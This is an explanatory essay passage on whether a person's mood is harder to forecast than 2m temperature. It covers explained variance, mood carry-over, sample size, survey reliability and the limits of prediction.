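In one of the US Midwest and Siberian examples in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026), temperature forecasts for five days ahead had a typical error of 2.74 °C, 0.47 times the usual size of departures from normal. Squaring 0.47 gives the unexplained share of the variance, 0.22, so the forecasts explained about 78%. With a carry-over of 0.4, the latest mood rating would explain 16% of the variance at the next survey, only a few hours later. The average carry-over within each person in the SemEval diaries was close to zero, so the latest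 rating would explain even less there.

By this standard, mood is much harder to predict than temperature, at least for now and over the first week or so of a forecast. The comparison somewhat favours the weather, because the temperature forecasts use millions of measurements and the mood forecast uses one. But adding text or phone data has not yet made mood nearly as predictable as temperature.

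Whether mood is harder to predict than weather can depend on what is being forecast. A month ahead, neither can be predicted well for a particular day, and the best forecast for both is something close to normal. That forecast will usually be right for someone whose mood hardly varies, just as a forecast of no rain is usually right in the Sahara. The average mood of a large group is also easier to predict than one person's.

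More data could ease some of the limits on mood forecasts. With 14 ratings, an estimate of one person's carry-over has a margin of error of roughly ±0.5, so a forecaster can't tell whether that person's moods last. With 400 ratings, or about four and a half months of three surveys a day, the margin falls to about ±0.09. Asking several questions in each survey would reduce random error in the ratings. If four questions each had a reliability of 0.7 and independent errors, their average would have a reliability of 0.90, which would raise the highest possible correlation between forecasts and ratings from 0.84 to 0.95. Records of sleep, plans and quarrels could provide information about causes that the diaries leave out.

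More data of this kind would not help predict a phone call nobody has planned yet. It also wouldn't correct a person's consistent errors, such as always reporting a better mood than she feels, because her ratings would agree with each other. And if she changes, years of old ratings may no longer describe her.

Even these limits depend on what the forecaster knows. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that nobody can call an outcome unpredictable without specifying what information is available. A forecaster who has only the woman's diary would not expect her sister's call, but might if they also knew that the sister always calls on Sundays.

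It is unclear whether mood is harder to predict than weather in principle. Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted by running a good model many times from almost identical starting points and measuring how quickly the forecasts diverge. Nobody has a model of a person good enough for that experiment, and it can't be done with a real person, who can't live through the same day twice.
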